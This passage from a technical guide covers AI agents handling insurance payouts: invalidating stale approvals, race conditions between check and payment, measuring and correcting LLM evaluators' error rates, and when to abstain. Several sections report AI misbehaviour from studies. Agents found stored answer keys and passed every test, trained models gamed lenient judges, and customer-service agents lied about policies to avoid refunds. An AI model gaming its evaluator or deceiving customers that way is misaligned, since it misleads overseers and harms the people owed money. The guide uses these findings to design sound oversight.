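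The experiment is more informative about how to match news to decisions. A notice may announce work at an electrical substation without naming the restaurant that will lose power. In the 128-decision stream, a keyword search based on the text of each decision delivered 62% of the notices that mattered. Adding every background fact on file to the search delivered all of them, but also 89 of the 96 misleading notices. In the third method, a model wrote a few *watch conditions* for each decision, describing events that would undermine it. These conditions delivered 92% of the notices that mattered and only 20 of the misleading ones.

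Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly ignored the misleading notices. It got 93.0% of decisions right with all the background facts and 91.4% with watch conditions, compared with 78.9% when the search used the decision text alone. Qwen3-235B got at most 64.1% right with any of these methods because it abandoned so many good decisions. Its main weakness was timing. It gave up the decision every time a disruption had ended before the user's plans began, while Claude never did.

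Code can make some of these comparisons. In the 75-decision stream, Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 85.3% to 92.0% with a rule that dropped news of disruptions starting after the user's activity, although a difference of five decisions could be due to chance.

For the kitchen floor, the watch conditions might be a revised repair estimate, a premium payment that the bank returns, or a second claim for the same address. If any of these happens before noon on 13 March, the program can hold the payment and reopen the decision.

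### An approval tied to its reasons

Watch conditions rely on a model to foresee what could invalidate a decision. The insurer can also have code record what an approval depended on and cancel the approval when any of it changes. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. In its insurance claim example, an agent may approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review.

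1. **Approval.** The agent approves a claim at $4,800. A controller, which is ordinary code, stores the approval with its *read set*, the list of every input behind the decision and its value at the time. The read set includes the amount, the $5,000 limit, the version of the payment rules, the agent's authority and the evidence that the rules require.
2. **Change.** Before payment, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The new figure enters a log to which programs can only add.
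3. **Invalidation.** The amount is in the read set, so the controller marks the earlier decision as stale and applies the rules again. The new amount needs senior review, and the controller returns "escalate".
4. **Review.** The payment waits while a senior adjuster reviews the claim. The controller records that decision in the log and checks all the current requirements before it gives permission to pay.
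5. **Recheck at dispatch.** Just before the transfer, the program that holds the payment credentials asks the controller whether the permission is still current. If anything in the read set has changed since, the program holds the payment again.

An unrelated change, such as a new phone number for the customer, doesn't invalidate the approval. But if the estimate rises to $7,200 and then returns to $4,800, the old approval stays invalid. Someone may have had a good reason for raising the estimate, so the claim needs a new decision.

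As written, the Cedar rules for payouts would not catch this change, because they test the amount in the payment request, which would still be $4,800. A rule that checked the current estimate would catch it, and Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that a simple threshold check at dispatch would detect the increase.

The read set is more useful in their second example, which concerns insurance for a commercial property worth $8.2 million. A senior underwriter reviews three departures from the insurer's guidelines and approves the policy. An inspection company then reports a fourth. The policy would still pass a rule that checks only for a senior underwriter's approval. But the read set contains three departures and the current file contains four, so the controller cancels the permission before an agent can issue the policy.

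The method works only if every payment goes through the controller and every relevant event reaches the log before the payment does. If the revised estimate is still in an adjuster's inbox, the controller will let the $4,800 payment through. The read set must also be complete. If the programmer forgets to include the list of guideline departures, the fourth departure won't affect the controller's decision. And if software misreads the revised estimate as $4,700, the controller will apply the rules correctly to the wrong number.

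### The 42-case replay

Bhadane and colleagues tested their design on 42 cases that they wrote themselves. Each case was a scripted sequence of facts, approvals and proposed actions, with no live agent. Something was wrong in 27 of the cases, and the other 15 had no problems. The researchers compared the system with a version that judged each action only once.

In 15 of the proposed actions, later events invalidated an approval. The new system identified all 15 and held 14 before they took effect. The other had already gone out while its approval was valid, so the system had to compensate for the result afterwards. The simpler version identified none of the 15 and let them all through. Of the 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, the other eight were already faulty when the agent proposed them, and both versions stopped those.

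The simpler version could not have done better, because it is designed not to check a second time. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a policy engine that rechecks at dispatch could detect many of the same changes, but they did not test one. The replay therefore shows that the program follows its specification, but not how much an insurer with good policy checks would gain from it. Two of the four authors use runctrl.ai email addresses, which suggests a commercial interest that the paper doesn't declare.

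The figures on added human review are still useful. Escalations to a person rose from 5 to 14 out of 43 proposed actions. One clean case required an unnecessary second approval because its amount had changed, even though it stayed within the same limit. An insurer could reduce unnecessary approvals by recording "below $5,000" in the read set instead of the exact amount, as long as no other rule depends on the exact amount.

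Keeping irrelevant inputs out of the read set also limits unnecessary work. In a separate test, 10 to 20 irrelevant events occurred while each of five approvals was pending. A version that treated any change to the file as relevant repeated 74 decisions and cancelled all five approvals, while the selective version repeated no decisions. Hsu and colleagues found the same problem with whole files. In both tests, however, the researchers already knew which changes mattered. An insurer has to work that out itself, and it should include an input when in doubt, because an extra review usually costs less than a wrong payment.

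### Checks just before the payment

Even a good log can lag behind the live systems, so the precondition check queries those systems directly. Besides checking cover and earlier payments, it should confirm that the customer's bank account is still the same.

The program that makes these queries should log in with an account that can read the data but not change it. That way, a bug in the check or an instruction hidden in an invoice can't alter a record or send money.

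A dry run tests more of the operation. The payment program performs every step except the final write and lists what it would have changed. Code can then compare that list with the approval, which covers one claim, one payee and 3,700 dollars. If a missing claim number would cause the program to pay all 214 approved claims in the queue, the dry run lists 214 payments and the program stops. A query about the kitchen-floor claim alone would not have revealed the error.

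Both the query and the dry run describe the system at the moment they run, and the payment comes slightly later. Suppose a timeout makes the pipeline start the same claim a second time, so that two processes are working on it at once:

| Time | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.00 | reads "unpaid" | |
| 10:00:00.05 | | reads "unpaid" |
| 10:00:00.08 | pays 3,700 dollars | |
| 10:00:00.13 | | pays 3,700 dollars |

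Both checks returned the correct status, and the customer received $7,400. The Cedar rule that forbids a second payment would also have allowed both requests, because the claim was unpaid each time the program loaded it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem.

### How wide the gap is for agents

Agents widen the gap between checking and acting because a language model has to read the result of a check before it writes the next tool call. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined TOCTOU-Bench, their set of 66 simulated tasks involving banking, travel, messaging and office work. They reviewed the correct sequence of tool calls for each task by hand and found that in 56 tasks, a later call relied on something an earlier call had read. An agent might read a calendar and then book a meeting in a free hour that someone else has just taken. The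 figure of 56 counts tasks where such a failure could happen, not failures that were observed.

Their automatic detector missed most of these tasks. GPT-4o first labelled risky pairs of tools from their descriptions, and a monitor then looked for those pairs. The monitor detected 25% of the exposed tasks when it examined the correct sequences, but only 14% with the agent's own plans. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of such plans from 55 to 53.

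Lilienthal and Hong also report that their defences together reduced the share of runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. The 12% figure is hard to reconcile with the 55 risky plans. It equals about 8 of the 66 tasks, close to the number the monitor could detect, so it probably leaves out most of the exposed runs.

Combining the two calls into one tool had a much larger effect. It cut the average gap between check and action from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds because the model no longer had to read one result and write another call. But process A in the table also had a 0.08-second gap between its check and payment, and process B read "unpaid" during that gap.

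Browser agents can take several seconds between reading a page and acting on it. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed web pages and five real websites that changed while the agent was planning its next step. In one test, the agent had to buy a ticket only if it cost no more than $600. The page showed $500 when the agent looked and $700 by the time it clicked. All ten agents failed this test. Three agents selected buttons by their identity in the page's code instead of their position on the screen, so they didn't click pop-ups that had covered the intended button. But those three also failed every test in which a price, a stock level or a deadline changed, because the intended button was still there.

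Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one of the agents. While the model planned, the browser recorded changes to the page's content and layout, and the program cancelled the planned action if there were any. The check reduced the agent's failures from all 14 cases to none in ten runs of each case, and added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions had no measurable effect.

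Every test involved a recorded change, so a monitor that stops at any such change was bound to do well. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that on ordinary websites it would also stop for harmless changes, such as a new advertisement. The program also used separate commands to check the page and to click, which left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the click.

### Joining the check to the action

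A shorter gap makes this kind of failure rarer, but the insurer can rule it out only if the system that holds the record performs the check and the change as one operation. Databases can do this. Each claim record has a version number that rises by one with every change, and the program makes its write conditional on the version that it read:

```sql
UPDATE claims
SET    status = 'paying', version = version + 1
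WHERE  claim_id = 'C-204117'
  AND  status = 'approved'
  AND  version = 7;
```

If processes A and B both read version 7, the first update to reach the database changes one record and raises its version to 8. The second update matches no record with version 7, so it changes nothing. The database reports how many records each update changed, and only the process whose update changed a record may send the money.

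Checking the version is safer than checking only the status. Between the read and the write, an adjuster may have put the claim on hold, corrected the payee and released the claim. The status is "approved" again, but the version is no longer 7, so the update fails and the process has to read the corrected record.

The condition covers only the records it names. If the policy lapses in another table, the claim's version stays at 7, so a check on the claim alone still passes. To catch the lapse, the insurer can lock both records and check both versions before the write, all in a single database transaction (a group of operations that take effect together or not at all). The read set from the approval shows which other records belong in the condition.

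Web pages don't support conditional writes. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers accept an action together with a condition, such as the price the agent saw, and carry out the action only if the condition still holds. Until browsers offer this, an insurer that lets an agent pay through a supplier's website has to accept a small gap between the agent's last check and the payment, during which the price could change. A direct connection to the supplier's system is better if it supports conditional writes.

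The bank is also outside the insurer's database, so the insurer can't update its own record and move the money in one operation. If the bank makes the transfer but its reply gets lost, the payment program has no record of whether the money left, and a second attempt could pay the customer twice even though the approval is still valid. The program should send each payment with an idempotency key, a unique label that stays the same on every retry. A bank that supports these keys recognises the repeat and returns the first result without paying again. If the bank doesn't support them, the insurer may discover a duplicate only when it compares its records with the bank statement, and then it has to ask the customer for the money back.

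## How do you know an evaluator can be trusted?

The insurer's evaluator, here a language model with written instructions, judges whether the plumber's report and the photographs support the conclusion that a pipe burst. To find out how often the evaluator is wrong, the insurer has to compare the evaluator's verdicts with those of qualified people on claims that were not used to build it.

### The procedure

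1. Draw claims at random from those the pipeline has handled, including the ones nobody complained about.
2. Have adjusters label each payout as good or bad from the full file, without seeing the evaluator's verdict. Two adjusters label each claim separately and then settle their differences.
3. Split the claims into a tuning set and a held-out set. Keep claims from the same storm or the same customer together, so that near-copies don't end up on both sides.
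4. Use the tuning set to write the evaluator's instructions and choose its threshold, the score at which a claim passes. Then fix both, along with the version of the model.
5. Run the evaluator once on the held-out set and count each kind of error.
6. Repeat the measurement on fresh claims after any change to the evaluator, the agents or the kind of claims that come in.

Adjusters who can see the evaluator's verdict may drift towards it, which would make the evaluator look more accurate than it is. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model to judge whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue, and acknowledges this flaw in its labelling form, which displayed the model's verdict.

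Labels from people are expensive, and some developers let a model supply most of them. In one test described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, senior engineers scored code quality in 15 directories, and a model tuned to match their scores rated the other 39. According to the paper, results on that test mostly measure agreement with another model.

### Error rates and calibrated scores

Two numbers describe an evaluator that flags or passes each payout. Sensitivity is the share of bad payouts it flags, and specificity is the share of good payouts it passes. The rate of false passes among bad payouts is one minus the sensitivity, and the rate of false alarms among good payouts is one minus the specificity. Many papers on language-model judges define sensitivity as the share of *correct* answers that a judge accepts, which swaps the two terms.

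An evaluator may also return a score, such as 0.9 for a 90% chance that a payout is good. The scores are calibrated if about 90% of the payouts scored 0.9 are good, and likewise for every other score. Calibration is different from a low error rate. If 88% of payouts are good, an evaluator that scores every payout 0.88 is perfectly calibrated but can't separate good payouts from bad ones. Another evaluator might give every good payout 0.6 and every bad one 0.5. Its scores are badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.55 separates the two groups without error.

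The insurer can use a calibrated score to decide what to do with one claim, but it needs the error rates to know how many bad payouts a given threshold lets through.

### From flags to bad payouts

Suppose the insurer's evaluator has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and it flags 14% of all claims. The flags include some good payouts and leave out some bad ones, so 14% is not the share of bad payouts. If *b* is that share, the flag rate *f* is

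$$f = \text{sens} \times b + (1 - \text{spec}) \times (1 - b)$$

Solving for *b* gives the correction that the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

$$b = \frac{f + \text{spec} - 1}{\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1} = \frac{0.14 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.09}{0.75} = 0.12$$

So 12% of the payouts are bad. For 10,000 claims, the full picture is:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
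|---|---|---|---|
| Bad payouts | 960 | 240 | 1,200 |
| Good payouts | 440 | 8,360 | 8,800 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

Of the 8,600 payouts that pass, 240 are bad, or about 2.8%. Nearly a third of the flagged payouts are good. The 2.8% depends on the share of all payouts that are bad, as well as on the evaluator. If 30% of the payouts were bad and the error rates stayed the same, 8.3% of those that pass would be bad.

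*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language-model judges and shows that the raw figure can be too high or too low. With the insurer's error rates, the flag rate overstates the share of bad payouts when the true share is below 20% and understates it when the true share is above 20%. An insurer that watched only the flag rate would therefore underestimate any rise in that share.

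*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a model that decided whether two review comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. The model was right on 61 of the 70 labelled pairs that were similar and 91 of the 94 that weren't. The researchers used those 164 labels to correct estimates covering 65,704 pairs. They calculated margins of error by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs, since comments on the same paper aren't independent. None of the labelled pairs consisted of two comments by people, so the correction relies on an untested assumption that the model's error rates are the same for such pairs.

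### How many labels are enough

The corrected estimate of 12% depends on how accurately the insurer measured the two error rates. If it used 100 bad and 100 good payouts, the method of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 17% for the share of bad payouts. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, because good payouts are far more common, so a small error in the false alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. Splitting the same 200 labels into 150 good and 50 bad payouts would make the interval a little narrower.

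That split would make it harder to measure how many bad payouts the evaluator misses, which usually matters more to an insurer. Even if the evaluator catches all of 100 bad payouts, its true miss rate could still be near 3%, at 95% confidence. An evaluator with a miss rate of *m* has a (1 − *m*)¹⁰⁰ chance of catching all 100, and that chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 0.03. To bring the limit down to 1%, the insurer would need about 300 bad payouts without a miss. If 12% of payouts are bad, finding that many takes a random sample of about 2,500 claims.

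An evaluator's detection rate is harder to measure when bad cases are rare. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example with 950 routine items, 30 borderline ones and 20 defects. A representative sample of 100 contains only two defects, so missing one changes the detection rate by 50 percentage points. Sampling the same number from each group solves this, but the results need reweighting to match the real mix.

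The insurer can't know in advance which payouts are bad, but it can sample flagged and passed payouts separately. Adjusters could label a random 200 of the 1,400 payouts the evaluator flagged and a random 400 of the 8,600 it passed. They would find about 137 bad payouts in the flagged sample and 11 in the passed sample. Adding these counts without weighting them would suggest that the evaluator catches 137 of 148 bad payouts, or 93%. But each flagged payout in the sample represents 7 payouts, and each passed one represents 21.5. Weighting the counts accordingly gives the correct sensitivity of 80%.

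The estimate of the misses still depends on only 11 payouts, so it is rough. If adjusters see only flagged claims, as in many review queues, the insurer can't find any misses.

### Why agreement misleads

Many developers report only the share of cases on which the evaluator agrees with people. For the insurer's evaluator, that share is 93.2%. A program that passed every payout would agree with the adjusters on 88%, so most of the evaluator's agreement requires no skill. If only 2% of payouts were bad, the evaluator would agree on 94.7% and the program on 98%, so the program would score higher despite catching no bad payouts.

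Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found this effect in the labels of a grammar test. Each item is a pair of sentences, one of which the test's writers had labelled acceptable. About 20 people judged each of 348 English pairs, and for 19 of the pairs (5.5%), half or fewer chose the sentence labelled acceptable. Tang and Qu also had a panel of three models from different developers judge the pairs, and took the majority vote as the panel's answer.

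The panel agreed with the human majority on 94.9% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But it flagged only 1.7% of the pairs and caught 11% of those whose label people rejected. A single person agreed with the majority on 86.9% of pairs but caught 47% of the rejected labels. An author who chose between them by agreement would pick the panel, even though it missed far more of the bad labels.

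Only 16% of the single person's flags were right, compared with 29% of the panel's. The English result also depends on just 19 pairs, and the gap was much smaller in a larger French test, where the panel caught 39% and one person caught 50%. People may also reject a label because of a difference in dialect, not because it is a mistake. Agreement is still a poor measure, because a validator that flagged nothing would have scored about as well as the panel.

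Kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, shows part of the problem. In another of Jarmak's examples, a grader and the reference labels agree that 85 of 100 items pass and 5 fail. They disagree on the other 10, five in each direction. Agreement is 90%, but kappa is only 0.44, and the grader catches only half of the failures. Because kappa combines two kinds of error in one number, an insurer also needs the sensitivity and the specificity.

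Comparing overall rates can hide errors too. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other. Because these partly cancelled out, its overall rate was off by only four percentage points despite 24 wrong verdicts.

### An acceptance rule and its 30 items

Some researchers decide in advance what standard an evaluator must meet. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested whether customer-service agents lie when lying would benefit the company, for example by inventing a policy to avoid a refund they know is owed. A model read each conversation and judged whether the agent had made a false claim.

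To choose that judge, two people independently labelled 60 conversations without seeing any model's verdict, then settled their disagreements. They used 30 to develop the judge's instructions. They labelled the other 30, which came from test conditions not used in development, only after the instructions were final. A judge had to reach a kappa of at least 0.70 on both sets, and people could reject at most 15% of the lies it reported.

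The paper calls this second figure a false-positive rate, but that term normally means the share of honest conversations that the judge calls lies, not the share of flags that are wrong. In the insurer's table, 31% of flags are wrong, while the false-positive rate in the usual sense is 5%.

Neither condition directly limits how many lies a judge misses. If an agent lied in 15 of 30 conversations, a judge that reported 11 of the lies and nothing else would have no wrong flags and a kappa of 0.73. It would pass despite missing 27% of the lies. The kappa condition does catch worse cases. One candidate, a DeepSeek model, failed with a kappa of 0.60 on the development set. People rejected none of the lies it reported, so all of its errors were lies it had missed.

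Thirty items are also too few for a reliable verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on the 30 development conversations, with five errors and a kappa of 0.638, but agreed with the people on all 30 held-out conversations. Five errors in 30 is compatible with an error rate anywhere from 7% to 34%, and no errors in 30 with a rate of up to about 10%. Gemini might well have passed with a different set of 30 development conversations.

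Two judges, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, met the standard. When both graded the same larger set of conversations, the lie rates they reported for a given model and condition differed by 6.8 percentage points on average and by up to 16. Part of the gap arose because the program counted Haiku's unreadable replies as "no lie". Gemini, which had failed the standard, differed from GPT-5.1 by only 3.4 points on average. Every tested judge's results supported the study's main comparisons, such as agents lying more when told to. A standard like this can be enough for finding which of two conditions is worse, but an insurer that wants to know how many bad payouts it makes needs a more exact measurement.

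*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used even fewer cases. It validated a judge of agents that reverse-engineer programs against one author's labels for 15 runs. Overall agreement was 94.2%, but this includes stages that ordinary code scored without error. Agreement was 88.3% on the stages the model judged, and 12 out of 15 on the hardest of these, with a confidence interval from 54.8% to 93.0%. One run accounted for four of the seven disagreements, so the 60 model-judged decisions amount to fewer than 60 independent tests.

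### Where the correction breaks down

The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth. The insurer's evaluator has a *J* of 0.75. If *J* were 0.1, a one-percentage-point error in the flag rate would become a ten-point error in the corrected share.

When labels are sparse, correcting for the evaluator's errors can produce a rate below zero, which is impossible. Suppose the evaluator flags 4% of claims in a good month, but the insurer has measured its false alarm rate as 5%. The corrected share of bad payouts is then −1.3%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labelled titles from outside one film catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative.

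An evaluator's error rates can also depend on which agent produced the work. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to the same biology questions. Its *J* was 0.38 on the answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those by Gemma 3 12B, too low to distinguish from zero. On mathematics questions, the figures were 0.52 and 0.40. When Fiedler used one set of error rates to correct both models' results, one comparison favored the wrong model, with a narrow confidence interval around that incorrect result.

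An insurer that replaces its payout agent with a new model has to measure the evaluator again, even if the evaluator hasn't changed, because the new agent may make mistakes that the evaluator rarely catches.

Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, performed better in simulations. It starts from the share of bad payouts among the labelled claims and adjusts it for the difference in flag rate between the labelled and unlabelled claims. This works well if the labelled claims are typical of the rest. Lee and colleagues show that such methods can become biased when the mix of cases changes, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction stays accurate as long as the evaluator's two error rates stay the same. An insurer with a steady flow of fresh labels could therefore use PPI++, while one with older labels would have to use the Rogan–Gladen correction and assume that the error rates haven't changed.

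### How the measurement goes out of date

The correction still works if bad payouts become more common, but it can fail if they also change in kind. Suppose the share of bad payouts rises from 12% to 20% and the new ones resemble the old. The evaluator then flags 20% of claims, and the correction gives the right answer. If the extra eight percentage points instead come from invoices altered with image software, and the evaluator catches only 40% of these, it flags 16.8% of claims. The correction then gives an estimate of 15.7% bad payouts. The insurer would conclude that 3.8% of its passed payouts are bad, when the true figure is 8.7%. The evaluator's output would not show which kind of change had occurred, so the insurer has to keep labelling new claims.

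Leaked test cases make an evaluator or an agent look better than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes production systems in which agents found stored answer keys in their working environment and passed every test, although their true success rate was 68%. The paper recommends running tests in a sealed environment and adding canary cases, which a system that hasn't seen the answers can pass only by luck. The insurer could add ten claims with the deciding page removed and label each one "good" or "bad" by coin toss. An evaluator that matches all ten labels has almost certainly seen them, because guessing would succeed about once in a thousand tries.

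Repeated tuning gradually makes a held-out set less reliable. Suppose the insurer tests 20 versions of the instructions on the same 100 bad payouts, and each version's true catch rate is 80%. If the versions err independently, the best one will score about 87% by luck. Picking that version by its score makes the held-out set part of the tuning, so the insurer needs new claims to measure the version's accuracy.

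Automatic tuning can exploit faults in the test as well as luck. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a program that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference scores on a five-point scale. One rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the test software filled in a 3 each time. Because a constant 3 was closer to the average score than the judge's real ratings were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty rubric. A fixed check that rejected replies without ratings would have prevented this.

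Mistakes in the experts' labels distort the result. Suppose the adjusters label 1,000 payouts, of which 120 are bad, and wrongly mark 2% of the good ones as bad. That adds about 18 false entries to the list of bad payouts. A perfect evaluator would pass all 18 and so appear to miss 13% of the bad payouts. Tuning an evaluator to match the wrong labels makes the damage worse. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a software fault reversed some reviewers' decisions on contract clauses, and the optimising program deleted correct compliance rules to match the wrong labels.

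A second adjuster should therefore recheck the claims where the evaluator and the label disagree, and a random sample of those where they agree, since the evaluator may have made the same mistake as the first adjuster. Having a model remove doubtful labels is riskier. When Tang and Qu had a model do this, it also flagged many pairs whose labels people supported, and other language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on these than on the pairs it accepted. Deleting everything it flagged raised the other models' scores by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of pairs at random made no difference. An insurer that cleaned its test set this way would remove many of the claims that its evaluator gets wrong.

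### Agents that adapt to the evaluator

The error rates apply to payouts that nobody designed to get past the evaluator. If the insurer trains or tunes its agents to earn better verdicts, the agents may learn to produce payouts that the evaluator wrongly accepts.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how this develops. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the model received a reward for each one the judge considered met. The researchers ran the experiment with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models that took no part in the training graded the same answers, and the researchers counted the judge's credit for a criterion as wrong only if all three rejected it.

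At regular intervals during training, the researchers examined the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. With the weak judge, the share of these new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the scientific ones. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of medical criteria. That figure covers all medical criteria rather than just new credits, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they show why an error rate measured before training is a poor guide to what the model goes on to learn. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test, rose at first and then lost a quarter of that gain, while the weak judge's scores kept rising.

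With the stronger judge, between 15% and 28% of new credits were wrong, and the share didn't grow. The two judges made much the same mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, only implied the required statement, or addressed the right topic without making the right point. A payout agent could exploit all three mistakes by writing "the plumber attended and the damage is consistent with the claim", which doesn't say that the pipe burst.

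A better judge also can't make up for a missing criterion. After a model was trained with the stronger judge, graders with the checklist preferred its answers, but graders without the checklist preferred the original model's. The trained model covered more of the listed points but became less factually accurate and less concise. The insurer's checklist might likewise reward a complete explanation but have no item for an inflated price.

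The reference in this experiment is a panel of models, which can be wrong too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids that weakness by using access policies written in languages such as Cedar, for which a program can compute the exact result. In every repeat of the experiment, training against a checker that was too lenient led to lower true performance than training against the exact program, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them. The lenient checkers were also programs, so replacing a model judge with code doesn't prevent this loss if the code accepts too much.

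In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with small judges eventually earned very high scores from those judges, while the models' scores from a much larger judge fell. The fall was steeper when the small judges didn't reason before answering, but it also happened when they did, so reasoning seems to delay the problem without preventing it.

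Testing a model on held-out questions doesn't show whether an evaluator can be trusted if the same evaluator also scored the model in training. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that scores on held-out examples rose along with the training scores, which shows that the model hadn't just memorised its training questions. But the same evaluator gave both sets of scores, so both would also have risen if the model had learned to exploit it. The paper says it doesn't yet have an independent check of the evaluator.

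An insurer that never trains a model can still create the same pressure through retries. Suppose the payout agent redrafts a rejected proposal up to twice, and each draft of a bad payout has an independent 20% chance of passing. The chance that one of the three drafts passes is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so the evaluator's effective sensitivity falls from 80% to 51%. As with policy checks, telling the agent why each draft failed could make this worse, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* gives the same warning about graders. The insurer should therefore measure misses per claim, after all retries, rather than per draft.

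It also needs a measurement that the agents get no feedback from. The simplest is to have adjusters label a random sample of passed payouts every month and keep the results out of the agents' instructions and training. At the original 2.8%, a sample of 300 would contain about 8 bad payouts. If the rate had doubled, it would contain about 17, enough to notice in most cases. A sample of 100 would contain about 3 at the original rate and about 6 at the doubled rate, and the insurer could easily mistake one for the other.

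## When should the system decline to decide?

The file for the kitchen-floor claim was complete, but the evaluator gave the claim a score near the middle of its range. The chance of a wrong payout was too high, so the system sent the claim to an adjuster. The system should also abstain when the evidence is insufficient because a document is missing or out of date, or two documents contradict each other. Code can detect many of these problems, but the insurer has to estimate the chance of error from labelled claims.

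### Insufficient evidence

*SAFE-MR* (2026), a system that looks for rumours in posts with images, labels separately whether a post is false and whether the supplied evidence is enough to justify a decision. Removing evidence can make a decision unjustified without changing whether the post is true, so abstention isn't a third answer alongside "true" and "false". Similarly, missing information in a claim's file is a reason to postpone the decision, not to refuse the claim. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) likewise advises developers not to present an abstention to users as proof that no answer exists.

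For burst pipes, the insurer's rules might look like this:

| Gap | What the code finds | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No plumber's report on file | The system asks the customer for one |
| Out of date | The price list on file ended before the date of loss | The system fetches the list that applied |
| Contradictory | The report dates the burst to 3 March, the invoice to 24 February | An adjuster decides |
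| Unavailable | The policy database doesn't respond | The system retries, then holds the claim |

Some contradictions can be resolved without human review. Under the rules of *SAFE-MR*, a system need not abstain because of a conflicting source if that source is demonstrably unreliable or derived from another source. The January copy of the policy derives from the policy database, so a rule can give the database precedence.

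Code finds contradictions only in structured fields. If the report describes a sudden burst but a photograph shows old staining, a model or a person has to notice the conflict. The insurer can let a model add a reason to abstain, but shouldn't let it remove one that code has found.

Agents can also work around missing or conflicting information without saying so. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. Under its rules, an agent that silently picks one source when sources conflict, then proceeds, hasn't abstained. When a necessary tool keeps failing, the agent has to report the failure instead of inventing the missing information.

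The log should show where an abstention came from. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) points out that a verdict of "insufficient evidence" can mean that the model judge abstained or that a validation rule overrode the judge. If the insurer's log records both cases the same way, nobody can tell whether to fix the evaluator or the rule.

### Why a high score can't fill a gap

Suppose the evaluator gives 1,000 payouts a score of 0.99, and 990 of them are good, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. But 20 of the files lack a plumber's report, and 4 of those 20 payouts (20%) are bad, compared with 6 of the other 980 (0.6%), although every file has the same score. If a high score could override the missing report, the insurer would pay all 20, and a dishonest customer would gain by leaving out a report that mentions a slow leak.

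Models often produce confident judgments without the evidence they need. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) examined models that judge a robot's progress from camera images. When no camera showed the task, most of the models that compared pairs of images still reported progress. The paper recommends reporting insufficient evidence separately from a low score.

A model may give the right answer without the evidence because it learned the answer in training. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) therefore doesn't count every verdict reached without evidence as an error. Training is less help with an insurance claim, because the training data won't include facts such as when the customer's pipe burst.

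A confidence threshold can still detect many gaps in the evidence. On 195 short videos, *MiniVer-V* (2026) compared a model's check of whether the evidence was sufficient with a rule that changed any verdict below 0.8 confidence to "insufficient". Both reduced overconfident verdicts, and the threshold was competitive with the sufficiency check. But the sufficiency check also gave a reason for each abstention, which a person could inspect. The insurer needs that reason to know which document to request.

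### The price of an error

Once the evidence is complete, the decision to abstain depends on costs. Suppose a wrong payout costs the insurer $2,000 on average and a review costs $50. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed payout is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong payout and *r* the cost of a review. Paying automatically costs *pL* on average. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, a review costs *r* whatever the value of *p*. The insurer should therefore automate when

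$$pL < r, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{r}{L} = \frac{50}{2{,}000} = 2.5\%$$

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern recognition. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the general form, in which the system chooses the most probable answer only if its probability is above 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. Here *c* is 0.025, so the system needs to be more than 97.5% sure to answer.

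*c* can differ from case to case. If a mistake on the kitchen floor claim would lose the full $3,700, the threshold is 50/3,700, or about 1.4%. For a $300 claim it is 16.7%, so the insurer can automate small claims with much weaker evidence that the decisions are correct.

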